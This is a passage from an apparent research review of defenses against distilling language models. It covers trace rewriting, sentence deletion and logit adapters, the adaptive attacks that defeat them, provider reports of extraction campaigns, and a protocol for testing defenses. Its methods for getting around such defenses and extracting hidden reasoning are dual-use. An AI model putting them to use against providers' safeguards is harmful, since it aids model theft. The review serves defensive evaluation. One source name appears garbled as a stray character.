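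They tried two adaptive students against this defense. One paraphrased the traces with Parrot, a sentence-level tool that is older and weaker than DIPPER. The other used KPOD, a published method that gives more weight to the informative steps in a trace. Both scored lower than the naive student's 8.6% on GSM8K.

Parrot's failure is weak evidence that the defense holds up, because Parrot seems to damage any trace. When Ma and colleagues used it in a separate experiment on watermarks, it also lowered the student's score, even though the traces were ordinary apart from a short hidden message in a tenth of them.

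The attacks may also have had little reasoning to recover. Allouah and colleagues found that the median rewritten GSM8K trace in the published data is two words long. Neither paraphrasing nor reweighting can restore the missing steps. In another experiment, Ma and colleagues asked the teacher itself to solve problems in similarly dense vocabulary, and the student stayed within 3% of its undefended score. Difficult words alone therefore do not seem to stop a student from learning, although a 7-billion-parameter teacher may not have followed the instruction well.

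If lost content explains the result, trace rewriting is close to withholding the reasoning, and the attacks to worry about are those in which the student supplies its own reasoning. Ma and colleagues tested only the crudest of these, training on the final answers alone, and all three of their GSM8K students did worse with it than with the rewritten traces. They did not test reinforcement learning or a strong rewriter like the one that defeated the odd styles. The defense was also weaker when the provider used a smaller rewriting model. The naive student reached 23.6% with a 20-billion-parameter rewriter and 30.2% with a 7-billion-parameter one.

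TARS, the sentence-deleting defense of Hartman and colleagues, looks for "thought anchors", sentences that the model draws on repeatedly later in the trace. It finds them using the model's attention heads, the components that determine how much each new token draws on earlier ones. TARS selects the heads that focus on a few distant sentences and scores each sentence by how much attention those heads give it. It then deletes up to $k$ sentences, starting with expressions of doubt, then plans, then self-checks.

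Besides the elaborate selection attack that backfired, Hartman and colleagues tried a simpler one, in which the attacker asked each question four times and kept the longest correct reply. Against TARS, this raised the student's MATH score only from 11.85% to 11.94%, whereas against ADS it raised the score from 7.94% to 10.97%. TARS thus resisted selection better, but under the best attack tried on each defense, the student still scored about a point higher against TARS than against ADS. TARS does have the advantage of leaving the teacher's answers unchanged, while ADS cut the teacher's accuracy by about 20 points in this test.

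Both attacks choose among damaged traces. TARS removes about ten sentences from every reply at this setting, so an attacker who asks four times never gets an intact one. A more natural attack would fill in the missing sentences, as Javaheri and colleagues did when they rebuilt reasoning from summaries, but nobody seems to have tried this on TARS. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the multiple-choice test MMLU, TARS did not lower even the naive student's score.

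### Filtering out unlikely text

The fourth design is the conflict-aware logit adapter (CALA), from *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*. CALA leaves the teacher unchanged and trains a small add-on that adjusts its logits, the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities. Training updates a proxy student to make it worse at imitating the teacher. The add-on learns to favor the tokens that this worse proxy would choose, while other terms in the training objective keep the output close to the teacher's normal writing. When these two goals conflict, training gives the first more weight so that the second cannot cancel it. The proxy isn't needed after training, so CALA adds only about 22% to generation time.

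In the adaptive test, the attacker discarded the fifth of the traces with the highest perplexity, meaning those the untrained student predicted least well. The table shows the student's GSM8K accuracy in percent at four strengths, with ADS set to give about the same teacher accuracy.

| Teacher, CALA / ADS | CALA, all traces | CALA, filtered | ADS, all traces | ADS, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
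| 89.7 / 89.7 | 55.5 | 56.4 | 61.0 | 59.6 |
| 83.5 / 84.0 | 50.8 | 54.0 | 55.7 | 56.7 |
| 79.2 / 78.9 | 47.3 | 51.8 | 50.4 | 50.0 |
| 65.1 / 64.8 | 34.2 | 44.6 | 38.6 | 41.3 |

Without filtering, CALA leaks less than ADS in every row. When the attacker can choose whether to filter, CALA loses that lead in the last two rows, where the attacker does slightly better against CALA than against ADS. Those slight differences could be chance, since these are single runs on roughly 1,300 problems, but the 10-point recovery at the strongest setting is much too large to be chance.

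This filter works poorly on ADS traces because it tends to keep their easily predicted loops. The CALA experiments did not test an attacker who deletes repetition, paraphrases the traces or checks answers.

### One failed attack is weak evidence

If the odd styles had been tested only against DIPPER, they would have seemed to withstand paraphrasing, which is what Ma and colleagues report about their own defense. The stronger rewriter, used on the same kind of traces, reversed that result.

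One attack gives only a lower bound on leakage, so a low score puts no limit on what a better attack could achieve. A search over many attacks cannot prove a limit either, but it gives much better evidence of one. If the best score stops rising after several people have tried hard to break the defense and tuned their attacks to it, a much better attack becomes less likely. A designer who runs one existing tool at its usual settings learns little when it fails, because the tool may be a bad one. Libon and colleagues add that the field has no shared threat model, so designers can each choose a different attacker and all report success.

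### Hard to notice and hard to undo

Hartman and colleagues designed TARS to be hard to detect, on the reasoning that an attacker who spots altered traces can filter them out or ask again. They also prove a bound on how detectable the deletions are. If $P$ is the distribution of shortened traces and $P_0$ that of normal traces of the same length, then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_0) \;\leq\; k\,m\,\log\frac{1}{\gamma}$$

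where $k$ is the number of separate deletions, $m$ is how many preceding tokens the teacher's next token depends on, and $\gamma$ is the smallest probability the teacher gives to any token it may use. The bound grows in proportion to the number of deletions, however long each one is.

With realistic numbers, the limit doesn't rule out almost perfect detection. Ten deletions, $m = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.001$ give a limit of about 6,900, but a divergence of 5 can be enough for a detector to err less than 1% of the time. The measured results are mixed. A language model graded the traces from 1 to 5. With up to ten sentences removed, the average grade fell only from 4.62 to 4.05 on MATH, but from 4.89 to 3.12 on GSM8K, where solutions are short.

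Even a defense that nobody could detect might be easy to undo. In *Antidistillation is Cheap*, the attacker ran the strong rewriter on every trace, so the rewriter did not have to recognize a style. The reweighting student of Allouah and colleagues does not have to identify altered traces either, since it only estimates which ones help. A defense can also be easy to notice but hard to undo. A reply consisting of "24" clearly lacks its reasoning, but editing cannot recover how the teacher got there. Being hard to notice protects against attackers who look for tampering before they act, and it may delay an attacker's discovery that the data are bad. However, it does not limit what a student can learn once the data are cleaned.

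### Error floors for every attacker

A proof that covers all attacks could remove the need to search for the best one. Two papers from 2025 claim results of this kind. *Fundamental Limits of Language Model Distillation under Stochastic Output Perturbations* analyzes a provider who randomly perturbs the outputs. It claims that for some kinds of perturbation, no attacker limited to a polynomial number of queries (one that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size) can bring the student's error below a constant.

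A short argument explains how such a floor is possible. Imagine two teachers, $A$ and $B$, that differ by a distance $\Delta$, and a perturbation that makes their outputs statistically identical. However many queries the attacker sends, the data look the same in both cases, so the attacker ends up with the same student $S$. By the triangle inequality,

$$\mathrm{dist}(S, A) + \mathrm{dist}(S, B) \;\geq\; \Delta$$

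and so $S$ is at least $\Delta/2$ away from one of the two. Fresh, independent noise has no such effect, because an attacker who averages $n$ replies shrinks it in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The perturbation has to hide the difference between $A$ and $B$ permanently. Customers who get the same outputs can't see the difference either.

*Un-Distillable LLMs via Entropy-Perturbed Logits* derives a lower bound on the loss of any student trained on deliberately blurred logits. The bound rises at least with the square of the amount of blurring. In the paper's experiments, students' losses stayed above the bound, which is consistent with the theorem but does not show how close a better attacker could come to it.

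A floor on error in this sense limits how closely the student can match the teacher, but the attacker usually cares about right answers. Suppose the teacher answers the airplane question with 24, the correct answer, in 90% of cases and 72 in the rest, and the provider's perturbation changes this to 60% and 40%. A student that copies the perturbed outputs perfectly is 30 percentage points away from the original teacher. But if it always gives its most likely answer, it answers 24 and is right every time.

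### What local processing cannot add

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models*, start from information theory. They consider an attacker who can see the teacher's logits, which are a much richer source than text alone. Their defense multiplies the logits $Z$ by a learned matrix before release, giving $Z'$. With $X$ for the text so far and $Y$ for the correct next token, they prove that

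$$I(X; Z' \mid Y) \;\leq\; I(X; Z \mid Y)$$

The quantity $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Here it measures how much the logits reveal about the text beyond what the correct token reveals. Fang and colleagues argue that a student learns from this extra context.

The theorem is a case of the data-processing inequality, which also applies to the attacker. Let $T$ stand for whatever distinguishes this teacher from other possible teachers, $R$ for the replies collected, and $W$ for anything the attacker makes from those replies on their own computers. Expanding the joint information in two ways gives

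$$I(T;R) + I(T;W \mid R) \;=\; I(T;W) + I(T;R \mid W)$$

If the attacker makes $W$ from $R$ alone, perhaps with some random choices, then $W$ reveals nothing about the teacher that $R$ did not, so the second term is zero. The last term cannot be negative. Therefore

$$I(T;W) \;\leq\; I(T;R)$$

Paraphrasing, filtering, voting and training cannot create information about the teacher that the replies lacked. Sending new queries can, because it adds to $R$.

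The inequality still holds when no information is lost, which weakens Fang and colleagues' use of it. They build their matrix by adding a correction to the identity matrix, and almost every matrix of this form has an inverse. Someone who knew the inverse could turn $Z'$ back into $Z$, so the two sides of their theorem are equal and the defense has removed no information.

The students' losses probably have another cause, which is that Fang and colleagues also train the matrix to misdirect a proxy student. By the end of training, the altered logits push the proxy's weights in a direction about 102 degrees from the original. This works on a student that trains on the logits as given. All four distillation methods in their experiments do so, so the defense has been tested only against naive attackers.

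### Answers from elsewhere

Even if a defense removed all information about the teacher, it would not cap the student's score. Let $G$ be the right answers to the task, and $E$ everything the attacker already has, such as answer keys, test programs and other models. The most that the finished student can contain about the answers is

$$I(G; R, E) \;=\; I(G; E) + I(G; R \mid E)$$

The provider can shrink only the second term. An attacker who trains on an answer key or against a program that checks answers uses the first term.

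How useful a trace is for training also depends on more than how much information it contains about the teacher. Deleting the repetition from an ADS trace cannot add such information and may remove some, but students trained on the edited traces perform much better.

All the students in Fang and colleagues' experiments also trained on the correct solutions supplied with the datasets, so the results show how much the attacker's own material can matter. The table gives the students' accuracy with those solutions alone and with the teacher added. The teacher columns show the best result from the four distillation methods, since an attacker would also choose the best one.

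| Student and test | Solutions only (%) | With undefended teacher (%) | With defended teacher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | 68.4 | 74.1 | 71.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 58.8 | 63.8 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | 36.5 | 41.2 | 37.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 46.9 | 48.1 | 42.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH-500 | 49.4 | 52.6 | 46.6 |

The largest drop Fang and colleagues report is 12 points, for the 1.5-billion-parameter student with one method. An attacker who can switch methods or ignore the teacher loses at most 4.9 points in any row. In three of the five rows, the attacker does better by ignoring the defended teacher.

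Fang and colleagues describe an ideal defense in which the logits reveal only the correct next token. Distillation then becomes ordinary training on correct solutions, and the 1.5-billion-parameter student would still score about 58.8%.

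## How naive are the attackers that providers report?

Most public evidence about real attackers comes from the companies whose models they copy and from the US government. These reports can show whether attackers adapt their queries, but they reveal much less about how attackers process the responses before or during training, because providers can't see which responses attackers delete, rewrite or give more weight.

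### Three campaigns against Claude

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said it had identified the companies "with high confidence" from network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, matching observations by industry partners.

| Company accused | Exchanges | What Anthropic says the company sought |
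|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewrites of politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

Even the smallest campaign was almost 29 times as large as the 5,231-prompt set that Libon and colleagues used. The totals don't show how many prompts were different, so we can't tell whether the attackers repeated questions to vote on the answers or to retry.

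The attackers did change their queries. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Moonshot later used a more targeted approach to try to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning. But MiniMax was reacting to a better product, and neither change shows that the attacker had noticed altered replies or cleaned its data.

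DeepSeek's requests differ most from the experiments. Some had Claude grade answers against a rubric, and an attacker can use such grades as rewards in reinforcement learning (RL). Anthropic adds that attackers collect tens of thousands of tasks for RL. This supports Javaheri and colleagues' assumption that attackers keep training after distillation. The grading requests also expose a gap in defenses that damage reasoning traces, such as ADS and TARS. A student that learns from grades doesn't imitate the grader's reasoning, so the damage matters only if it makes the grade wrong.

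The tasks also differ. About four fifths of the exchanges came from the MiniMax campaign, which targeted coding and tool use, while the adaptive tests of ADS and TARS used math problems.

### Later accusations and the replies to them

Anthropic returned to the subject in a September 2026 threat report. In a summary the next month, Anthropic said the report had found that overseas laboratories used distillation extensively to keep pace with US companies. One example was Zhipu (Z.AI), which Anthropic accuses of distilling the cyber capabilities of leading US models.

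In February, OpenAI told a committee of the House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. In September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation that began in early July and aimed to extract reasoning that the company hides from customers. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25, an average of four each. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by July 28, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the campaign.

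OpenAI says that people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of this activity. Johnson reports in CyberScoop that the company cited no technical evidence for this and declined to share more, for security reasons. Whoever was responsible, an operation that finds and exploits a flaw in how a provider hides reasoning is not naive.

The most direct description of adaptive attackers is in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Federal Bureau of Investigation. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. They say the attackers' tactics include "sophisticated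 quality evaluation frameworks to detect defensive countermeasures". If the agencies are right, the usual test uses an attacker less capable than the ones providers face.

The details call for caution because the dates as given can't be right. The agencies say DeepSeek collected data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, and list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the sources. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek may have used these models for later versions.

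The accusers also have their own interests. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reports that Austin Horng-En Wang, a political scientist at the research organization RAND, suggested that one reason to go public in February was to build a case against Chinese companies acquiring more chips. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that the Chinese government has warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese AI models.

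The reports are also a biased sample, because a provider can describe only the campaigns it has found. The best-hidden attackers are missing, and they may well be the most capable. Small, clumsy attackers may be missing too, because a company has little reason to write about them.

### Can subtle changes get past an attacker who checks?

The NSA, CISA and FBI advise providers to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers so that the attackers gain less from their campaigns. The agencies also say that attackers test for countermeasures, so the advice can work only if the tests fail to detect the alterations or if testing uses up enough of the attackers' resources.

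Whether attackers notice a defense depends on what they check. Comparing final answers with known ones catches wrong answers but misses damaged reasoning. A language model that grades readability would probably flag the junk in strong ADS traces, but might pass a trace from which TARS had removed a few sentences. Training a small test student on a sample of the replies and measuring its score is the hardest check to fool, because it measures how well a student learns from the replies, which is what the provider is trying to reduce.

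Suppose the attacker compares a student trained on recent replies with one trained on older replies that the attacker trusts. If both students score near 50% on a test of 1,300 problems, the 95% margin for their difference is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{1300}} \approx 3.8 \text{ points}$$

An alteration that lowers the student's score by 15 points would be easy to notice, while one that lowers it by 2 points would probably go unnoticed but give the provider little protection.

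Alterations could still do more harm than the check reveals. The attacker may test math and overlook damage to creative writing, or use a small test student that reacts differently from the full-size model. Some damage may also appear only later. In Javaheri and colleagues' experiment, low-strength ADS harmed the Llama student slightly before RL and much more afterwards, so a check made straight after distillation could easily have missed the damage. However, that setting also reduced the teacher's accuracy by a tenth, so the change was not subtle.

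The provider also has to alter enough of the attacker's training data. In *Antidistillation is Cheap*, students' scores clearly dropped only when the provider altered 75% of the replies. The agencies say attackers collect from several American companies' models. If an attacker took a quarter of its data from each of four providers, one of them could alter every reply it sent and still affect only 25% of the total. The 75% figure comes from one defense on grade-school math, so it may not hold elsewhere, but it supports the agencies' separate advice that providers share information about campaigns.

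Altering replies to suspected distillers can also harm honest customers, because detectors make mistakes. Suppose a detector catches 90% of distillation requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest ones. If 1% of a million requests come from distillers, it flags 9,000 of theirs and 990 honest ones. If only 0.1% come from distillers, it flags 900 of theirs and 999 honest ones, so more than half of the altered replies go to honest customers. These customers may act on a subtly worse reply without knowing it, whereas they could complain or go elsewhere if the provider blocked their request.

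Willison (2026) quotes a June statement in which Anthropic said that users can see when it intervenes against distillation attempts. The company said that another set of safeguards in its Claude Fable 5 model, by contrast, limits the model's effectiveness without telling the user. A provider that blocks visibly gives up the chance to waste an attacker's training run, but it avoids giving honest customers bad replies that look normal.

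### Anthropic's defenses of October 2026

On October 12, 2026, Anthropic described defenses meant mainly to protect Claude's full reasoning. In the company's own test, a student model had learned more from that reasoning than from summaries.

许 describes three layers of defense. The first restricts the use of reasoning records across models, conversations and accounts, and stops new API accounts from editing certain earlier parts of a conversation. The second is a two-stage classifier that looks for requests that try to extract reasoning, with a stated false-positive rate below 0.1%. The third applies tighter usage limits, charges for some blocked requests, and bans to accounts that keep sending such requests. Anthropic says it has banned tens of thousands of accounts, often less than two hours after a campaign began, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's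 reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026).

Honest customers are charged even for requests that the classifier blocks by mistake, and some developers have had to update their software. Anthropic warns that a temporary workaround for those who haven't can significantly increase the number of tokens the model produces.

OpenAI has reported a similar improvement. In its internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to O'Shei. If attempts like those in the July campaign succeeded at these rates, 16,000 prompts would have yielded 8,640 traces from the older model and 32 from the newer one. But these rates apply only to the attacks OpenAI tried, and an attacker who designed new attacks for GPT-6.2 Astra might do better. O'Shei also objects that hiding this reasoning hurts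 customers, who pay for reasoning tokens and need to read them to notice when an automated process is going wrong.

### What the 90 to 99% figure counts

Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its methods have reduced "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" by around 90 to 99%, as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). Anthropic estimated the reduction from activity on its own platform, so it can count only the extraction that it recognizes.

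In an invented example, attackers take 100 units of reasoning before the new defenses, and the provider recognizes 80 of them. Afterwards the recognized amount falls by 95%, to 4 units. If the 20 unrecognized units stay the same, attackers now take 24 units, a reduction of 76%. If some attackers have also escaped notice and the unrecognized amount has doubled to 40, the total is 44 units, a reduction of only 56%. The provider measures a 95% reduction in both cases, because its count falls by the same amount whether an attacker gives up or escapes notice.

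The figure also measures the amount of data, not the quality of the students trained on it. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls quantity "a pretty crude way to measure impact", because adding a teacher's outputs to training is difficult and sometimes makes the student worse. Even a small amount can matter. One percent of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February would be 160,000, about as many as it attributed to DeepSeek and about 30 times the size of the datasets in the GSM8K experiments. These are exchanges, not reasoning tokens, so the comparison is only rough.

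The count also excludes final answers and summaries, although an attacker can train on both. Javaheri and colleagues rebuilt useful reasoning from summaries of short math solutions. If attackers switched to that method, the number of extracted reasoning tokens would fall even if their students did not get much worse. To find out how much protection the controls give, Anthropic would have to estimate what students could learn from everything attackers can still collect.

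According to Radar Digital, Anthropic concedes that no skilled and determined attacker has yet tried to get past all the new defenses together, and that it can't say how long its results will hold. The figure therefore measures how the defenses performed against the attackers who came in the first weeks or months. It gives no lower bound on how they would perform against the strongest attacker.

### Is it worth stopping only weak attackers?

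A defense that a determined attacker can beat may still be worth having if it makes the attack expensive. Charging for blocked requests can do this. If each request costs $c$ and a share $s$ of attempts succeeds, one extracted trace costs $c/s$ on average when the provider charges for failures. At one cent per request, a fall in the success rate from 54% to 0.2%, as in OpenAI's tests, would raise the cost of a trace from about 2 cents to $5. If failures were free, each trace would cost one cent in fees at either rate.

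The extra cost deters attackers for whom distillation was barely worthwhile. A small company may be unable to afford thousands of accounts, a capable rewriting model and repeated test runs, so it may buy a license or use an open model instead. A large developer that expects to save a great deal on training has much more reason to continue. The companies that the US agencies name are mostly large or well funded, so the defenses are weakest against the companies facing the most serious accusations.

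Delaying the attacker may matter more against such companies. MiniMax's rapid switch to a new Claude model suggests that attackers value the newest capabilities. If a defense delays them by six months, they may be copying a model that its developer has already replaced. A delay also gives a provider time to find the accounts involved. Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training.

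How much a provider can raise an attacker's costs depends on other providers. 许 reports Anthropic's warning that attackers can switch to less protected models, which would undo much of one company's effort. An attacker will not pay $5 for a trace from one provider if a nearly equivalent trace costs a few cents elsewhere. Anthropic also says that it gave up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers, so a provider that does nothing keeps that kind of business.

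The main argument against weak defenses is that people may trust them too much. Javaheri and colleagues warn in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that a wrong threat model "can give a false sense of security". A provider who believes that altering replies has solved the problem may spend less on finding coordinated accounts, or never try defenses that work on whole batches of replies, which Javaheri and colleagues think could be more effective.

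This danger is greatest when a weak defense replaces a stronger one. Savani and colleagues hoped that protection against distillation would let providers show reasoning that they now hide. Suppose a provider that returned only answers to grade-school math questions tested ADS against a naive student, saw it score 34%, and decided that this was low enough to publish the reasoning. Allouah and colleagues found that the same student scored only about 3% after training on questions and answers, but 52% after training on ADS traces with more weight on the useful ones. Publishing the reasoning would therefore have made the provider's model much easier to copy. If the provider had kept the reasoning hidden and added a weak defense to the answers, the main risks would have been the cost and the harm to honest customers.

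## How should a defense be tested so that the result says something about stronger attackers?

Researchers who study adversarial examples that fool image classifiers spent years learning how to test defenses. Most of the defenses they proposed passed the tests in the papers that introduced them but failed soon afterwards. Defenses against copying image classifiers and against detecting training data later failed in similar ways.

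### Adversarial examples, 2018 to 2020

An attacker who wants to fool an image classifier usually follows the gradient, the direction of small pixel changes that most increases the classifier's error. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses that a leading machine learning conference had just accepted. Seven relied on making the gradient useless, for example by adding randomness or a step that has no gradient. Images that fooled the classifier still existed, but standard attacks could no longer find them. By estimating the missing gradient, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defenses completely and the other partly.

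Adversarial training was one of the two defenses that did not rely on this effect, and its published claims held up. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), the method still withstands attacks in practice, but it scales poorly to large models and lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

Designers responded by testing their defenses against adaptive attackers. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share who did so rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then chose thirteen recent defenses, almost all of which came with an adaptive test, and used existing techniques to reduce the accuracy of all thirteen to well below the published figures. Designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without adapting it to their own,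 but no single attack would have worked on all thirteen.

### The nasty teacher

The closest precedent for distillation is a defense for image classifiers. A classifier gives a probability to every class, and a student learns from the wrong classes too, since a photo of a cat that looks slightly like a dog says something about both. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Undistillable*, trained a "nasty teacher" that still ranks the right class first but gives misleading probabilities to the others. Up to a constant, training minimizes

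$$\mathrm{CE}(T) - \omega\, D_{\text{KL}}(T \,\|\, N)$$

where $T$ is the nasty teacher's output, $N$ is a normal teacher's, and $\mathrm{CE}$ is the usual classification loss. The second term rewards the nasty teacher for differing from the normal one, and $\omega$ sets how much this counts.

Ma, Chen and colleagues tested the defense fairly broadly, varying the student's architecture, the amount of data and the temperature, which flattens the teacher's probabilities as it rises. The defense worked at every temperature they tried, from 1 to 20. But they still trained every student to match the teacher's outputs.

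*Distilling the Undistillable* (Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues, 2022) then showed two ways to learn from a nasty teacher. One raises the temperature to 50 or more, which shrinks the false peaks, and mixes in the correct labels. The other trains a series of further models, each as different as possible from the one before, and averages their outputs. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes. The last column gives the best result from these attacks, alone or combined with an earlier attack, Skeptical Student.

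| Student | No teacher (%) | Normal teacher (%) | Nasty teacher, ordinary distillation (%) | Nasty teacher, best attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CNN | 58.4 | 62.4 | 58.6 | 61.3 |
| MobileNetV2 | 68.9 | 72.8 | 3.2 | 71.7 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 71.4 | 74.4 | 63.7 | 75.2 |

The first two students recovered about 74% of the gain available from a normal teacher, and the third did better than it did with a normal teacher. Skeptical Student alone had raised MobileNetV2 from 3.2% to 66.9%, but this did not decisively break the defense, because MobileNetV2 reaches 68.9% with no teacher.

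Jandial and colleagues also proposed a stronger nasty teacher, but they appear to have tested it only with ordinary distillation, the kind of test the original nasty teacher had passed. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) applies the idea to language models, describing versions of Gemma and Qwen trained to be "undistillable".

### A defense designed for an adaptive attacker

*ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) tests adaptive attackers. The provider in this test returns altered confidence scores from a classifier, and the attacker tries to recover the original scores before training a student model. The attacker knows the defense, can query without limit and can apply the same alteration to any scores.

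The main test attack averages the possible original scores that the defense would have turned into the scores the attacker received. Searching every possibility would take too long, so Tang and colleagues searched only near the true scores. This gave their attacker help that a real one would not have, which makes the test stricter.

One version of ModelGuard assumes that the attacker uses the scores roughly as received, and the other is designed for an attacker who recovers the original scores as well as possible. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, ModelGuard protected better against adaptive attacks than earlier defenses did, with less harm to customers. However, it never changes the top-ranked class, so an attacker can ignore the scores and train on the top-ranked classes alone.

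### A membership inference attack that came back

*Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (Jain, Upman and Gowda, 2026) uses membership inference to detect the training data of tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens for a language model. A tokenizer learns its vocabulary from its training text, and a rare string becomes a token only if it occurs often enough in that text. If a website often uses a rare string that is also a token, the site was probably in the training text. The attack scores each site by how much of its text consists of such tokens.

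Jain and colleagues measure success by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. If three members score 9, 6 and 4, and three non-members score 7, 3 and 2, the member scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.78.

Without a defense, the attack had an AUC of 0.822. Deleting the tokens most distinctive of member sites reduced it to 0.548, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. But the attack reached 0.653 after Jain and colleagues retuned it for the defense, and another attack reached 0.694 by exploiting the smaller pieces that a member site's text breaks into after the deletion. The naive attack therefore kept 15% of its original advantage over guessing, while the best adaptive attack kept 60%.

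Another defense limits how much any one site can influence the vocabulary. The attacker scored 0.523 against it with a vocabulary of 12,000 tokens, but 0.725 with 200,000, a realistic size for a commercial tokenizer. Distillation experiments with 3-billion-parameter students could similarly overstate how well a defense works against attackers training larger ones.

### What carries over to distillation?

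An attacker who wants to fool a classifier needs only one altered image that works, and can try several methods on each image. A distillation attacker needs a student that answers many questions well, and normally has to choose one way of training it. Let $s(a,x)$ be 1 if attack $a$ succeeds on test item $x$ and 0 if it fails. Over $N$ items,

$$\max_a \frac{1}{N}\sum_x s(a,x) \;\leq\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \max_a s(a,x)$$

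Carlini and colleagues recommend that tests of classifiers count an item as lost if any attack succeeds on it. Scoring each attack across all the items and reporting the best score suits distillation better. Two attacks that each succeed on a different half of the items together break a classifier completely, but they would give a distillation attacker two mediocre student models. Combining the students' answers could recover some of the difference.

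The distillation attacker also gets slower feedback. Athalye and colleagues ran up to 10,000 small steps per image and could check at once whether an image fooled the classifier. Testing a distillation attack requires training a student. The delay hinders attackers, but it also means researchers try fewer attacks, so a weak defense may go unbroken for longer.

Other differences favor the attacker. A student can learn from the good replies without repairing the bad ones, and it can also use answer keys or its own attempts. Partial success is useful too, since recovering half of the lost points still improves the student.

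The counts from 2018 and 2020 support the prediction that the first published tests of a new distillation defense will usually understate leakage, especially if the designers reused existing attacks, but they don't give the probability that the defense will fail. The ADS results fit this prediction. The nasty teacher's failure is more relevant than the counts because its attacker was trying to distill a model, but that attacker saw a probability for every class, which text-only customers don't see.

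### A test protocol

A test should begin with a threat model that states the call budget, the prompt budget and the interface, as Libon and colleagues propose. Otherwise, a designer can dismiss any successful attack by saying the defense was never meant to stop it. Carlini and colleagues say that the attacker should also know how the defense works, because a provider can't count on keeping a method secret. The provider may keep a small secret, such as a random key, if it is easy to replace and customers can't infer it from the replies.

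The researcher then measures how well the student performs without distillation and after distillation from the undefended teacher. If these baselines are close, the defense has little gain to block, and the researcher should choose another student or harder problems. An attack that includes RL needs its own baselines with RL. Otherwise, what the student learned from RL alone will be counted as a gain from the teacher.

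The naive attacker comes next, because this test is cheap and allows comparison with older papers.

A defense that passes should face several adaptive attacks of different kinds. Two paraphrasing tools are almost the same attack, so it is better to include attackers who edit replies, select among them, ask again or keep training. At least one attack should target how the defense works. The student's training method can vary too. Liu and colleagues compare six attacks, including one that trains the student to prefer the teacher's replies to its own and another that trains it against a second model that judges its replies. They found that a defense's effectiveness varied across attacks.

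An attack may fail because it is flawed rather than because the defense is strong. To check, testers can run it on undefended replies and see whether it damages good data, as the paraphrasing tool Parrot seems to. They can also run it on a defense it should beat to see whether it works at all. The attacker's best score should not fall with more calls to the defended model, unless the defense reacts to the extra calls.

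Evaluators should report the highest student score that any attack achieves against each defense, but the highest of several noisy scores tends to be an overestimate. If five attacks are equally good and their scores have independent errors with a standard error of 1.4 points, the highest score will be about 1.6 points too high on average. Choosing the best attack on one set of problems and reporting its score on another removes this bias.

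Designers may spend months building a defense and only an afternoon attacking it. A researcher comparing defenses should set them to the same teacher accuracy and allow the same number of trial attacks against each. Otherwise, the defense that was attacked least may look strongest.

The researcher should repeat the main experiments with several random seeds, because training runs vary, and with student models from more than one family. The comparison by Liu and colleagues, though broad, used only Qwen models to test defenses. The researcher should also measure how much the defense reduces accuracy and the readability of the reasoning for customers, and how much waiting time and how many extra calls it adds, at the same strength setting that produced the protection.

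Finally, the report should list the attacks that failed and those that nobody tried. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that poor testing persisted partly because earlier papers described only the attack that finally worked. Releasing the code and the defended replies would also help others try new attacks. Carlini and colleagues note that rebuilding the defenses for the 2018 study took five times as long as evaluating them.

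### The protocol applied to an invented defense

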